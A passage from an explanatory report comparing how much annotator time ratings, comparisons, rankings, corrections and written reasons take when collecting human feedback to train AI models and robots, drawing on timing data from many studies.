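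| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | 15 | 12–46 (experts' medians) | 21–28 (experts' medians) |
| Shankar and colleagues | Videos of an assistive robot | 10 | – | 44 (mean) |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Conversations | 21 | 56–57 (mean) | – |
| de Langis and colleagues | Prompt and two responses, 356 words | 300 | – | About 90 (estimate, reading the responses only) |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal work | Practising lawyers | 284 (median, with rubric) | 115 (median) |
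| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts in each occupation | – | Over 3,600 (mean) |

Medians can understate the total time needed. Carterette and colleagues used them because gaps of several hours between some judgements had inflated the means. In the painting study, the ratings took about 7 expert-hours and the comparisons about 108. If the experts judged all five aspects of a painting or pair at one viewing, those totals average 34 seconds per painting and 42 seconds per pair. Someone who planned the comparisons using the medians of 21 to 28 seconds would then set aside only half to two-thirds of the hours needed.

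### Is a comparison quicker than a rating?

Comparisons took less time than ratings for web pages, captions, artworks and legal work. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging videos of computer-generated gestures finished each page about 6 seconds sooner when they chose between videos than when they rated them (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.8 seconds). Ratings were quicker for the robot clips, as they were for the lander flights in Koppol and colleagues' study. For the Chinese paintings, the time ranges for comparisons and ratings overlap.

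These results make sense if a comparison adds reading but saves some deciding. Let r be the time needed to take in one item, and let d be the time needed to settle on an answer. Any shared context, such as the newspaper article, takes equally long in both cases. A comparison is then quicker when

$$r < d_{\text{rate}} - d_{\text{compare}}$$

Suppose that, after reading, someone needs 10 seconds to rate a summary on a ten-point scale but 3 seconds to choose between two summaries. The comparison saves 7 seconds of deciding but requires reading a second summary. At four words a second, a person reads 28 words in 7 seconds, so comparing would be quicker for one-sentence captions and slower for the 100-word summaries of the swimming-pool article.

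Ratings take longer when the scale is demanding, because the person has to remember what each score means and apply it consistently. The web-page assessors chose from five labels between "Bad" and "Perfect". The people watching robot clips had only two labels, so they had little to remember. The lawyers had to work through a whole rubric, so their 4.73 minutes is a poor estimate of the time needed to give a single overall score.

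The design of a rating scale affects how long rating takes, even when the material stays the same. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways for online workers to rate how positive or negative a product review was. A single slider was the quickest. Versions that asked about positive and negative feelings separately all took longer than the equivalent single scale and were no more accurate overall when checked against the reviewers' own star ratings.

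People comparing two items may already have read one of them. In the web-page study, the winner of each comparison stayed on screen to face the next page, so most comparisons introduced only one new page, just as a rating does. Carterette and colleagues checked whether this familiarity explained why comparisons were faster by looking only at judgements where a page appeared for the first time. Comparisons still took 3.89 seconds, against 6.33 for ratings. But the other page was usually familiar in those cases too, so the check does not show that comparing two new pages is quicker than rating one.

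de Langis and colleagues found that annotators often skipped the ends of responses, and skipped more of the response they went on to reject, probably because they recognised early that it was weaker. Annotators also spent time rereading. In 54% of trials, they went back to a part they had already left, most often in the response they eventually chose. A planner who estimates comparison times from word counts should therefore expect some estimates to be too high and others too low.

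There is less evidence that comparisons are easier to get right, at least for chatbot responses. The web-page assessors agreed with about 76% of one another's comparisons, but only about 66% of the preferences inferred from ratings. Comparisons also produced more consistent judgements of the gesture videos. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people both rate and compare the same chatbot responses, 720 pairs in all. Their agreement on which response was better was about the same either way, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.38 from ratings and 0.40 from comparisons. The researchers found no evidence that comparing was easier or less ambiguous.

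### Covering a whole set of items

Learning which of two items is better takes one comparison or two ratings, so the times per query can't be compared directly. Even for the robot clips, one comparison took less time (6.9 seconds) than two ratings (8.6 seconds), although the two ratings also give some idea of how good each clip is.

With more items, the advantage can reverse. Ranking n items by rating them takes n judgements, but there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. For the 15 web pages that a search query could have in the study by Carterette and colleagues, the median times give these rough totals:

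| Method | Judgements | Estimated time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every page | 15 | 95 |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 |
| Sort the pages and drop bad ones | About 40 | 115 |

Sorting saves time by skipping comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. If page A beats B and B beats C, assessors don't have to compare A with C. This works only if preferences are consistent in this way, as they were for over 99% of sets of three pages. Assessors could also mark a page as bad, which removed it from all later comparisons. Even with both shortcuts, the comparisons took slightly longer in total than the ratings, although each comparison took less than half as long as a rating.

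The gap is much larger in the painting study, where the comparisons took 108 hours and the ratings 7. The comparisons took so much longer because the experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each of three categories of 50 paintings. The experts agreed more closely on the rankings from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. This advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements of each type, so it did not come only from having more data. They eventually combined the two methods, using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the five-point scale and the comparisons to order the paintings.

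For small sets, comparisons can be both faster and more accurate than ratings. The lawyers judged three versions of each piece of work, and three items form three pairs, so it takes three judgements to rate every item or to compare every pair. Comparisons took less than half the time of rubric scoring and recovered the intended order of quality much better (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150). Yang and colleagues created the three quality levels by giving different prompts to one AI model. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, but the prompts may have changed qualities that readers notice and the rubrics don't reward.

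Developers who train a reward model rarely need to compare every pair, because each comparison is a training example on its own. The time per query therefore matters more to them than the time to rank a complete set. Ranking the complete set matters when the goal is to score particular outputs or learn one person's preferences among a fixed list of options.

### Forty-one comparisons in half an hour

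In the assistive-robot study, Shankar and colleagues showed participants recorded videos of a robot preparing a meal to learn how fast each person wanted it to move, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. To prevent extreme fatigue, they stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41, at an average of about 44 seconds each. Full coverage required 153 comparisons, which would take about 112 minutes at the same pace.

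| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s |
| Open-ended comments | 6 min 16 s |
| 41 comparisons | 30 min (time limit) |
| All 153 comparisons | 112 min (estimate) |

The full set of comparisons would have taken about 27 times as long as the questionnaire and 18 times as long as the comments. The actual time could be longer, since participants were already badly fatigued after 30 minutes, or shorter if they got faster with practice. Participants rated the comments as less burdensome than the comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

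The researchers included comparisons of every pair, though this is inefficient, because a method that infers missing comparisons can get some preferences wrong. For example, someone may prefer fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, yet dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them. If preferences were consistent, a standard sorting method could put the 18 options in order with at most about 60 comparisons instead of all 153. That would take about 44 minutes, still seven times as long as the comments.

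The study doesn't establish whether the quicker methods taught the robot as much. Participants and occupational therapists approved of the behaviour rules that a language model derived from the comments, but nobody tested these against rules learned from the other two methods, partly because the comparisons were incomplete. The 4 minutes for the questionnaire also exclude the time researchers need to write new questions for each new ability or setting, which an oversight budget should also include.

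### Ranking several items at once

Asking about more items in each query can yield more information per answer. Picking the best of five summaries settles four of the ten possible pairs, and ranking all five settles all ten. The person reads the same five summaries either way, so the additional pairs add only the time spent deciding on and expressing the answer.

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators pick the best of five summaries for each of 500 articles. For another 500, the annotators ranked as many of the top summaries as they wanted. Ranking took longer, but the researchers plotted the times relative to text length and gave no figures in seconds. Average agreement on the best summary was also lower with ranking, at a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.59. The annotators had used the first interface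 for six months, but the ranking interface was new to them, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of both differences. Agreement in the ranking task had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations.

In best-worst scaling, people see a small set of items, usually four, and pick only the best and the worst. With four items, this settles five of the six pairs. Han and colleagues cite research in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If that figure is for one query with four items, the time per item is nearly the same for both methods. Han and colleagues also found that slider ratings gave results similar to those from repeated rounds of best-worst scaling, at a lower cost. Later sections give times for the four-way rankings in the onPanda study and the word rankings that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues modelled.

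In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a display that let people explore a simulated robot's movements and mark one group of movements as better than another. If someone prefers each of five movements to each of four others, a single answer supplies 20 pairwise comparisons.

Robots trained this way did better than robots trained on ordinary comparisons in all six test environments. When an algorithm chose the groups and people could not explore, groupwise comparison did better in only four of the six. People who could explore sometimes gave fewer preferences, but those preferences seem to have been more useful. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article from FCAI, the Finnish research centre involved, reports that participants gave more informative feedback in the same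 amount of time and that performance improved by up to 60%. There were few participants, and they found the display harder to use than side-by-side comparison.

Groupwise comparison may suit text less well than simulated robot movements. People can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over, so they can review 20 movements quickly. Reading twenty 100-word summaries at four words a second takes more than eight minutes, however good the display is.

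### Why close calls take longer

Comparison times also vary with how similar the two items are. White and colleagues found that a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating for one of their simulated robots. They attributed this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very alike.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, explains why this happens. It treats deciding as the gradual build-up of evidence, with a running total that starts at zero and moves towards A or B at an average speed v (the drift), while also fluctuating randomly. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold a, or B when it reaches −a. The total reaches a threshold quickly when one option is much better, because the drift is fast, and takes longer when the options are nearly equal, because its movement is then mostly random.

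With the size of the random movement set to 1, the model gives both the probability of choosing A and the average time spent deciding:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad E[t_{\text{decide}}] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with R(A) − R(B) equal to 2av. The drift-diffusion model therefore agrees with the usual assumption in reward learning but also predicts response times, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out. An extended version of the model adds a "non-decision time" for taking in the options.

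Here is what the formulas predict for someone who needs 20 seconds on average to decide between two equal summaries, after 50 seconds of reading:

| A's lead over B (points) | Chance of choosing A | Deciding (s) | Reading and deciding (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 65 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 7 | 57 |

Query selection that favours near-ties therefore makes comparisons slower. In this example, the total rises by less than a quarter, from 57 to 70 seconds, because most of the time is spent reading. The proportional increase would be much larger for two-second clips.

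Clearer questions may help when a choice is close. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sometimes told participants which feature it was unsure about, such as how close it should get to a person. These explanations made the comparisons easier to answer and lowered the workload participants reported. In the model, knowing what to look for may speed up the drift, although the study did not report whether people answered faster. Some participants were unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with everything else.

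### Response time as a sign of preference strength

If people answer faster when their preferences are strong, developers could learn more from response times and choices together than from choices alone. In the example above, a lead of four points and a lead of six produce almost the same choices, so it would take hundreds of answers to tell them apart, but the time spent deciding differs by about a third. Software can log response times automatically, so collecting them takes no extra human time.

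*ResponseRank* (2025) uses this idea to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. It treats response time as a signal of strength without modelling the full distribution of times. In support, it cites experiments in which people judged how strongly others felt from how quickly they answered, including in bargaining games, and evidence that models which learn preference strength generalise better.

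Strength of preference matters most when people disagree. Suppose nine people favour summary A by half a point each, and one person favours B by ten points. About 56% of the answers will be for A, so a reward model trained on the pooled choices will score A higher, even though B is ahead by 0.55 points on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* addresses this problem by assuming that each person follows a drift-diffusion process with their own drift. If all ten people had the threshold from the earlier example, the nine would take almost 20 seconds to decide and the tenth about 4, which would show that the tenth person's preference was much stronger.

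Real response times are harder to interpret. People answer quickly when they click carelessly, not only when they have a strong preference, and a long text can slow them down even when the choice is easy. People also work at different speeds. The six web-page assessors' median comparison times ranged from 2.09 to 4.13 seconds. A mixed-effects model like the one described earlier can adjust for the person, the text length and practice.

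Even with those adjustments, the signal may be weak for text. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed with each other spent 338 milliseconds reading each word, compared with 315 for those who agreed. The difference is only about 6 seconds out of 90 on a typical pair of responses. Other behaviour may be more revealing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, and Gooding and colleagues found that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their top choice. Neither measure requires extra work from the annotator.

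Another option is to ask people how strong their preference is. Carterette and colleagues tested a version of the comparison with an extra answer for definite preferences. The median time rose by about 10%, from 2.87 to 3.15 seconds. Assessors used the extra answer inconsistently, though. When one definitely preferred a page, another gave the same answer at most about a quarter of the time.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked people to show on a slider how much they preferred one robot movement to another. After ten queries, the system predicted people's later answers better with the slider than when they could only choose one movement or say "about equal". Participants found the slider slightly harder to use. The study did not report how long each answer took, so the slider may not give better predictions for the same amount of participants'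 time.

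## Time figures for corrections

A correction shows how to fix a poor summary, while a score of 4 out of 10 shows only that it is poor. Making a correction can take from a few seconds, for a click on an image, to more than ten minutes, for editing a long description. People spend much of that time finding errors or checking material that turns out to need no change.

### Rewrites, edits and clicks

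| Form of correction | What the person does | What mostly determines the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | Replaces the whole text with a new version | Length of the output |
| Post-edit | Edits the existing text until it is acceptable | Number of errors and how hard they are to find |
| One-word replacement | Replaces the first wrong word and lets the model write the rest again | Number of times the model goes wrong |
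| Clicks on an image | Clicks on areas that the system has wrongly included or missed | Finding the areas |
| Robot takeover | Steers the robot from the point where it goes wrong | Watching, then finishing the movement |

For every form except a full rewrite, the time is roughly

$$T = t_{\text{inspect}} + n\,t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{recheck}}$$

where n is the number of fixes. In the swimming-pool example, a correction took 43 seconds for someone who already knew the article, including 18 seconds of typing. With one-word replacement, they could stop at "The council has closed", swap "closed" for "voted" with a click, and let the model continue. If it continues with "to consult residents", the correction takes about 27 seconds plus any wait for the new text. If it makes another mistake, the person has to repeat the process.

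Light and heavy editing may take similar amounts of time when the text is short, as they did for the video descriptions in the study by Shahriari and colleagues.

### Correcting a translation or marking its errors

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared correction with marking. Ten students, most of them training as translators, reviewed German machine translations of English TED talks. Each student corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

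Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The estimated difference was 42 seconds per sentence (p = 0.01) in a mixed-effects model that accounted for differences between people, talks and sentence lengths. These two figures would imply about 10 seconds for marking and 52 for correcting, but those times are only a rough guide because the figures come from separate calculations.

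The students all corrected first and marked second, so practice may have made marking look quicker than it is. But practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, because correcting also took 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking.

Time varied more with sentence length than with the talk or the person. Sentences longer than 176 characters took about six times as long as shorter ones. The 42-second gap is therefore an average for this mix of sentences, and it is likely to be larger for longer texts.

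The students spent some of the extra time on changes that the translations may not have needed. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking, but only 3 of more than 1,000 when correcting. One student, for example, replaced a plain German phrase for "it was" with a wordier one. If about a quarter of the sentences were acceptable, correcting them anyway added around three hours of work. The true figure may be lower, because some unmarked sentences may have had missing words or word order problems, which students had no way to mark.

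People also agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked errors (0.20 beyond chance) than when they corrected them (0.54). A developer who needs several people to mark each sentence for a reliable answer would lose part of the time saved.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model further on the feedback. The model learned to reproduce the corrected sentences, while training on markings made the unmarked words more likely and the marked words less likely. BLEU and METEOR score a translation by its similarity to a human one, and higher scores are better.

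| Feedback used in training | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One-fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All markings | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the markings | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 43.5 |

The fairest comparison is between all the markings and one-fifth of the corrections, since they took about the same time. The markings did better on BLEU and equally well on METEOR. The researchers estimate that marking becomes more efficient after about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours) of annotation. With less time, it had no clear advantage.

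Three bilingual raters found little difference between the models trained on the full sets. They judged 64% of the marking model's translations to be at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65% of the correction model's. All the gains were small, so the results are modest evidence for either method.

The result for one score per sentence suggests that the exact position of the marks added little. A simple rating might have worked almost as well in even less time, but the researchers calculated these scores from markings instead of asking people for ratings.

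When they had the choice, the students marked 62% of sentences instead of correcting them. Yet six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, even though the fixed payment meant they earned more per hour by marking. Many corrected when a sentence needed new words or a different order, and marked when individual words were wrong. Letting people choose could save time while still collecting the corrections that can't be expressed with marks.

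The fivefold difference probably applies only to short material. With the long responses used by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking with reasons took 455 seconds per pair.

### Replacing a word and letting the model continue

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-word replacement tool developed at the AI company StepFun. The paper calls the method token-level correction because language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The annotator reads until the first wrong token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after the replacement, and the model continues from the corrected text.

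The researchers compared this method with two others. In post-editing, annotators edited the model's response in a text box until it was good enough to use as a training example. In ranking, they put four responses in order and recorded whether the best one was good enough.

Three annotators worked on 21 prompts asking for an image description. A Latin-square design divided the prompts into three groups of seven and rotated the methods, so every prompt went through all three methods but no annotator saw a prompt twice. The rates per hour and per minute in this table come from the mean times.

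| | Token-level correction | Post-editing | Ranking four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt (s) | 330 | 681 | 336 |
| Mean time per prompt (s) | 516 | 711 | 684 |
| Prompts with a usable response | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Usable responses per hour | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.43 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Preference pairs per minute | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
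| Workload (0–10, lower is better) | 3.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Judging by the medians, token-level correction takes half as long as post-editing and about as long as ranking. Judging by the means, it takes 27% less time than post-editing and 25% less than ranking. The two comparisons differ because of a few slow prompts. Ranking was quick for a typical prompt but very slow for some, probably because the annotator had to review four long responses to a difficult request. Post-editing was slow for most prompts, so its median and mean are close.

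Planning with the medians instead of the means would make ranking look slightly better than post-editing, at 5.6 usable responses an hour compared with 5.3. Calculated from the means, ranking produces only about half as many as post-editing.

Token-level correction saved time over post-editing partly because errors recur. If a description gets an object wrong in the first sentence and mentions it four more times, a post-editor has to find and fix all five. After a token-level correction of the first mention, the model usually stays consistent with the fix.

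Token-level correction also keeps the text close to what the model would have written, which can make it more suitable for training that model. The researchers measured this closeness with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Post-edited responses had 36% higher perplexity than the model's own responses, compared with only 1% higher for responses corrected at the token level.

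The count of preference pairs needs more caution. A pair consists of a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Token-level correction creates pairs automatically by matching the final response with the earlier versions the annotator rejected. These pairs share their opening text and come from a single chain of edits, so a reward model may learn less from seven of them than from seven unrelated pairs. The researchers have not yet tested how well models learn from token-level corrections.

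The sample is also only 21 prompts. Over those prompts, the gap between the mean times for token-level correction and ranking adds up to 59 minutes, so two prompts that each took half an hour longer than usual would be enough to produce it. The study covered one type of task and one model, and the annotators worked for the company that developed the tool, although none of them had helped to build it.

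Each method also ran on different software, with post-editing in POTATO and ranking in Argilla. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the interface. A fairer test would use one interface for all three methods.

The method depends on errors being rare. If the model makes an error in every sentence, the annotator has to stop and choose a replacement each time, and typing a new response may be quicker.

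### Checking work that needs no change

For images, *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 2019) measured how long people took to check an output that needed no change. The system drew a mask (a filled-in outline covering one object), and 100 full-time annotators clicked on areas that the mask had missed or wrongly included. The system then redrew the mask. Annotators could make up to four clicks in each of three rounds.

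Deciding that a mask needed no clicks took about 4 seconds. When annotators made changes, the first click took about 8 seconds and each further click about 3. The average round took 11.4 seconds, so a round with no changes still took over a third of the average time.

Rounds with four clicks were quicker than rounds with three. The researchers suggest that masks with large, obvious errors need all four clicks, which people can make quickly. Someone who stops at three has to decide that the remaining errors are too small to matter. Rounds slowed slightly, from 10.8 seconds in the first to 11.9 in the third, as the remaining errors got smaller and harder to find.

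Three rounds took a total of 34 seconds per object. Benenson and colleagues compare this with 108 seconds for drawing an outline by hand, at slightly lower quality. However, they estimated the 108 seconds from the speed reported for an earlier dataset. Sporring (2026) points out in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* that this is not the same as timing matched groups of people on both methods.

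Sporring's review also describes a physician who outlined 933 hearts in medical scans with the help of a model that learned from each correction. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand. By then the model had learned from hundreds of scans, so this difference overstates the time saved over the whole project. The timings also left out pauses of 20 seconds or more, which may have included time the physician spent looking at the scan.

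The number of edits is a poor predictor of how long a correction takes. Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, timed eight professional editors correcting the grammar of thousands of sentences, then tried to predict the times from sentence length and the number and type of edits. Their best models explained only about a third of the variation, and the typical error was 16 seconds or more for a task that took about half a minute. Rewording affected the time most, and whether a sentence needed any correction also made a noticeable difference.

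Outputs that need no change are common in everyday use. StepFun has used onPanda for more than 130,000 working sessions. Annotators accepted 49% of final responses about images without correction, along with 24% of those about audio and 54% of those from AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

The median image session took 1.65 minutes, but the company's total of 3,557 hours over 25,596 sessions averages 8.3 minutes per session. The same calculation for agents gives 25 minutes per session, below the reported median of 31, so the totals may measure time differently from the medians.

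### Starting from a pre-filled answer

Developers can try to save time by having a model suggest an answer for the person to check. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators who mark errors in translations and label each one by type and severity. Some started from scratch, while others revised marks made by an automatic system. Revising took 12% less time for Chinese-to-English translations, but only 2% less for English-to-German.

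The small savings make sense given how much work was left. The translators kept just under half of the automatic marks unchanged. They still had to read every sentence closely to find errors that the systems had missed, and they added about 1.7 new marks for every automatic one in Chinese–English and 2.0 in English–German.

Vadehra and colleagues found that editors correcting grammar needed 31.2 seconds per sentence when they started from the original text, and 26.8 or 27.5 seconds when one of two automatic tools had corrected it first. That is a saving of 12–14%. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that suggested labels for videos saved more time, about 23%.

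The time spent on inspection limits how much time any suggestion can save. Based on the earlier times for correcting the newspaper summary, a perfect suggestion could save at most 6% of the time for someone who has to read the article and 42% for someone who already knows it.

Larger time savings may mean that people have stopped checking. To test for this, Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among the real ones. On average, the translators left 13% of the false marks in place in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one translator left 79%. Even so, the suggestions improved the quality of the final marks overall. A company that uses pre-filled answers could plant false ones to find reviewers who accept them without checking.

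Suggestions can also make the work feel easier. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025), 12 people annotated and corrected translations. Average mental demand was 4.2 out of 10 without suggestions and 2.7 when a language model highlighted and explained possible errors. Each person worked on only two sentences per condition, so the result is weak evidence of how they would feel after a full day.

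### Correcting a robot

In robotics, the usual alternative to a correction is a demonstration, in which a person steers the robot through the whole task. A correction can take less time because the person takes over only when something goes wrong.

| Study | Seconds per correction | Seconds per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Zurbrügg and colleagues, after watching the full attempt | 17–21 | About 9–12 |
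| Zurbrügg and colleagues, after watching short clips | 10–13 | About 9–12 |
| Yan and colleagues | 9–16 | 19–49 |

In *VR-DAgger*, Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to correct a simulated robot hand that moved a pan, opened a drawer or turned a valve. In one version, the person watched each failed attempt in full and decided where to step in. In the other, the system picked three two-second clips from moments when the robot's control program was most uncertain, and the person chose one to correct. The clips saved about 8 seconds per correction, more than a third of the total time, without reducing how much the person had to demonstrate.

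On the hardest task, the robot also learned more from corrections than from extra demonstrations. It placed the pan successfully in 50% of attempts after 150 demonstrations, and in 72% after 50 demonstrations and 100 corrections made from clips. Each correction took at most 2.3 seconds longer than a demonstration, so the 100 corrections added less than four minutes of human time. Watching full attempts worked better than watching clips in difficult versions of the drawer and valve tasks, so the clips probably left out some useful moments.

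*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) found larger time savings. On a cube-sorting task, 25 extra demonstrations took 1,233 seconds and 25 corrections took 253. The robot trained with corrections succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 40% for the one trained only on demonstrations. However, the system recorded movements only after the operator had taken over, so these times may leave out the time the operator spent watching beforehand.

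Counting this watching gives a better idea of the working hours involved. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) had one operator supervise four robots at once and counted the whole session, including periods when the operator did nothing. Collecting 600 robot movements this way took 6 to 7 hours, or about 40 seconds of human time per movement. The project's 600 initial demonstrations took 64 hours, or more than 6 minutes each. Only 24 of those hours were recordings, and the rest went to preparation, resetting the equipment and breaks.

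People can also correct a robot while it is moving. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), ten participants pushed a robot arm away from a bad path during a 15-second movement. They spent less time pushing when the robot learned from each push than when it returned to its original path. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people taught a robot a new skill, picking up an object without stopping. This took an average of 19 rounds of correction and 5.4 minutes, or about 17 seconds a round.

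### When a correction repays its cost

A correction is a better use of time than a judgement if it provides more value per second. If V is the value of an answer for training and T is the time it takes, the condition is

$$\frac{V_{\text{correction}}}{V_{\text{judgement}}} > \frac{T_{\text{correction}}}{T_{\text{judgement}}}$$

In the translation study, a correction took five times as long as a marking, so it had to be five times as useful for training to justify the extra time. The training results suggest it was less useful than that, at least once the researchers had several hours of annotations.

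When a developer needs finished responses to train on, ranking helps only if at least one of the responses is good enough. If that happens for a share q of prompts, each usable response takes T_ranking / q seconds. With the mean times from the onPanda study, post-editing takes less time per usable response than ranking when q is below 684/711, or 96%. In the study, q was 52%. Token-level correction took less time than ranking on average, so it would be faster at any q. These thresholds are based on only 21 prompts, but on other tasks too, corrections should be most valuable when the model rarely produces a good answer by itself.

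Corrections stop being worthwhile when a summary has too many errors. For someone who knows the newspaper article, correcting the summary takes 25 seconds of reading plus 18 seconds per error, while typing a new one takes 150 seconds. Writing a new summary becomes quicker at about seven errors, or somewhat more if we include the time spent composing it.

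## Time figures for justifications and counterfactual answers

Asking people for reasons added almost no time to a judgement in some studies but roughly quadrupled the time in another. Several papers say giving reasons takes little extra effort, but this is true only under certain conditions. Much less timing evidence exists for counterfactual queries.

### Reasons added to a seven-minute comparison

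CH-Wang and colleagues report that their annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long responses and 455 seconds, or 9% more, to complete a fuller procedure. This involved highlighting passages they liked or disliked and ticking reasons for each one. They then ticked reasons for each response as a whole, chose the better response and wrote why. The average pair received about 10 highlights and 40 ticks.

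Thirty-six seconds allows only about 3.5 seconds for each highlight and its four ticks. At the speeds assumed for the swimming-pool summary (5 seconds per highlight and 2 seconds per click), the same input would take more than two minutes.

Highlighting may have replaced other work, since someone who marks problems while reading can choose by looking at the marks instead of rereading both responses. De Langis and colleagues found that people often reread when they compare, so there was probably time to save. This fits the proposed explanation that annotators had already read closely and worked out their reasons in order to compare.

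The 419 seconds may also include time spent writing an explanation, since the instructions for the comparison step asked for one and CH-Wang and colleagues do not say how they obtained the figure. If so, the 9% is the extra time for adding highlights and ticks to a comparison that already had an explanation. Typing 20 words takes about 30 seconds, so a comparison without an explanation might take 389 seconds, and the full procedure would take 17% longer than that. The researchers also dropped times far from the median, which removes breaks but may also remove pairs with unusually many faults to mark.

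The reasons seem worth the extra time, even if they added 17%. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version formed a training pair with the version before it. Four people then judged responses from the trained models. The model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on plain comparisons. A gap of 169 points means that people would prefer the first model's response about 73% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 81%). In the time spent giving reasons, annotators could have added only about 25 comparisons to the original 277, or about 50 if the true overhead was 17%.

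A footnote in the paper gives a much smaller gain, from 1612 to 1634. But 1612 is the score for another method that also used the highlights, so it is the wrong baseline for deciding whether to collect them.

Unlike the comparison-trained model, the highlight-trained model also had a round of training on the rewritten responses before it learned from the pairs. That round alone gave a score of 1377, no better than the untrained model's 1383, so it probably does not explain the gain by itself.

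Annotators might not need to mark as much. When the researchers randomly cut the training pairs from 1,303 to 277, the score fell only to 1620. They suggest that marking a single passage per response could work well, though they did not time annotators doing this.

The 455 seconds also don't include the work of writing the list of reasons. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words for 100 responses, and the researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. A team with a different task, such as judging code, would need a new list and should allow time for a similar pilot.

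### Written feedback on short texts

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) found a much larger difference. They hired experienced annotators to work on summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the same person compared two summaries, wrote feedback on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary.

| Task | Mean time (s) | Average length of the text written (tokens) |
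|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61.5 | – |
| Written feedback | 182.5 | 20 |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 | 41 |

Typing accounts for little of the time spent writing feedback. Twenty tokens are about 15 words, which take 23 seconds to type. Most of the remaining time was probably spent finding the main fault and deciding how to describe it. Writing feedback took nearly as long as writing a new summary, and the 13-second gap is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of times as independent.

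The true gap between comparison and feedback times may be larger. The researchers kept only times between 20 and 420 seconds, and using the same limits for every task tends to shrink the difference between query types. They also do not say which task's time includes reading the post. The comparison came first in the instructions, so if its 61.5 seconds include that reading, feedback on an unfamiliar post would take longer than 182.5 seconds.

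The length of the material explains part of the difference between the two studies.

| | CH-Wang and colleagues | Scheurer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone (s) | 419 | 61.5 |
| Time added by reasons (s) | 36 | 182.5 |
| Increase | 9% | 297% |

The two percentages differ by a factor of about 35, with a factor of 7 from the longer comparison and a factor of 5 from fewer added seconds. If reasons had added only 36 seconds to the Reddit comparisons, the time would still have increased by 59%. Three minutes of feedback would have increased the time for the long comparisons by 44%.

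The added seconds differ because the annotators did different work. CH-Wang and colleagues let people mark faults as they noticed them and tick reasons from a list. The Reddit annotators had to assess a summary before comparing it with anything, decide which fault mattered most and describe it in their own words. A planner should therefore take the added seconds from a study with a similar answer format and calculate the percentage from the length of their own material.

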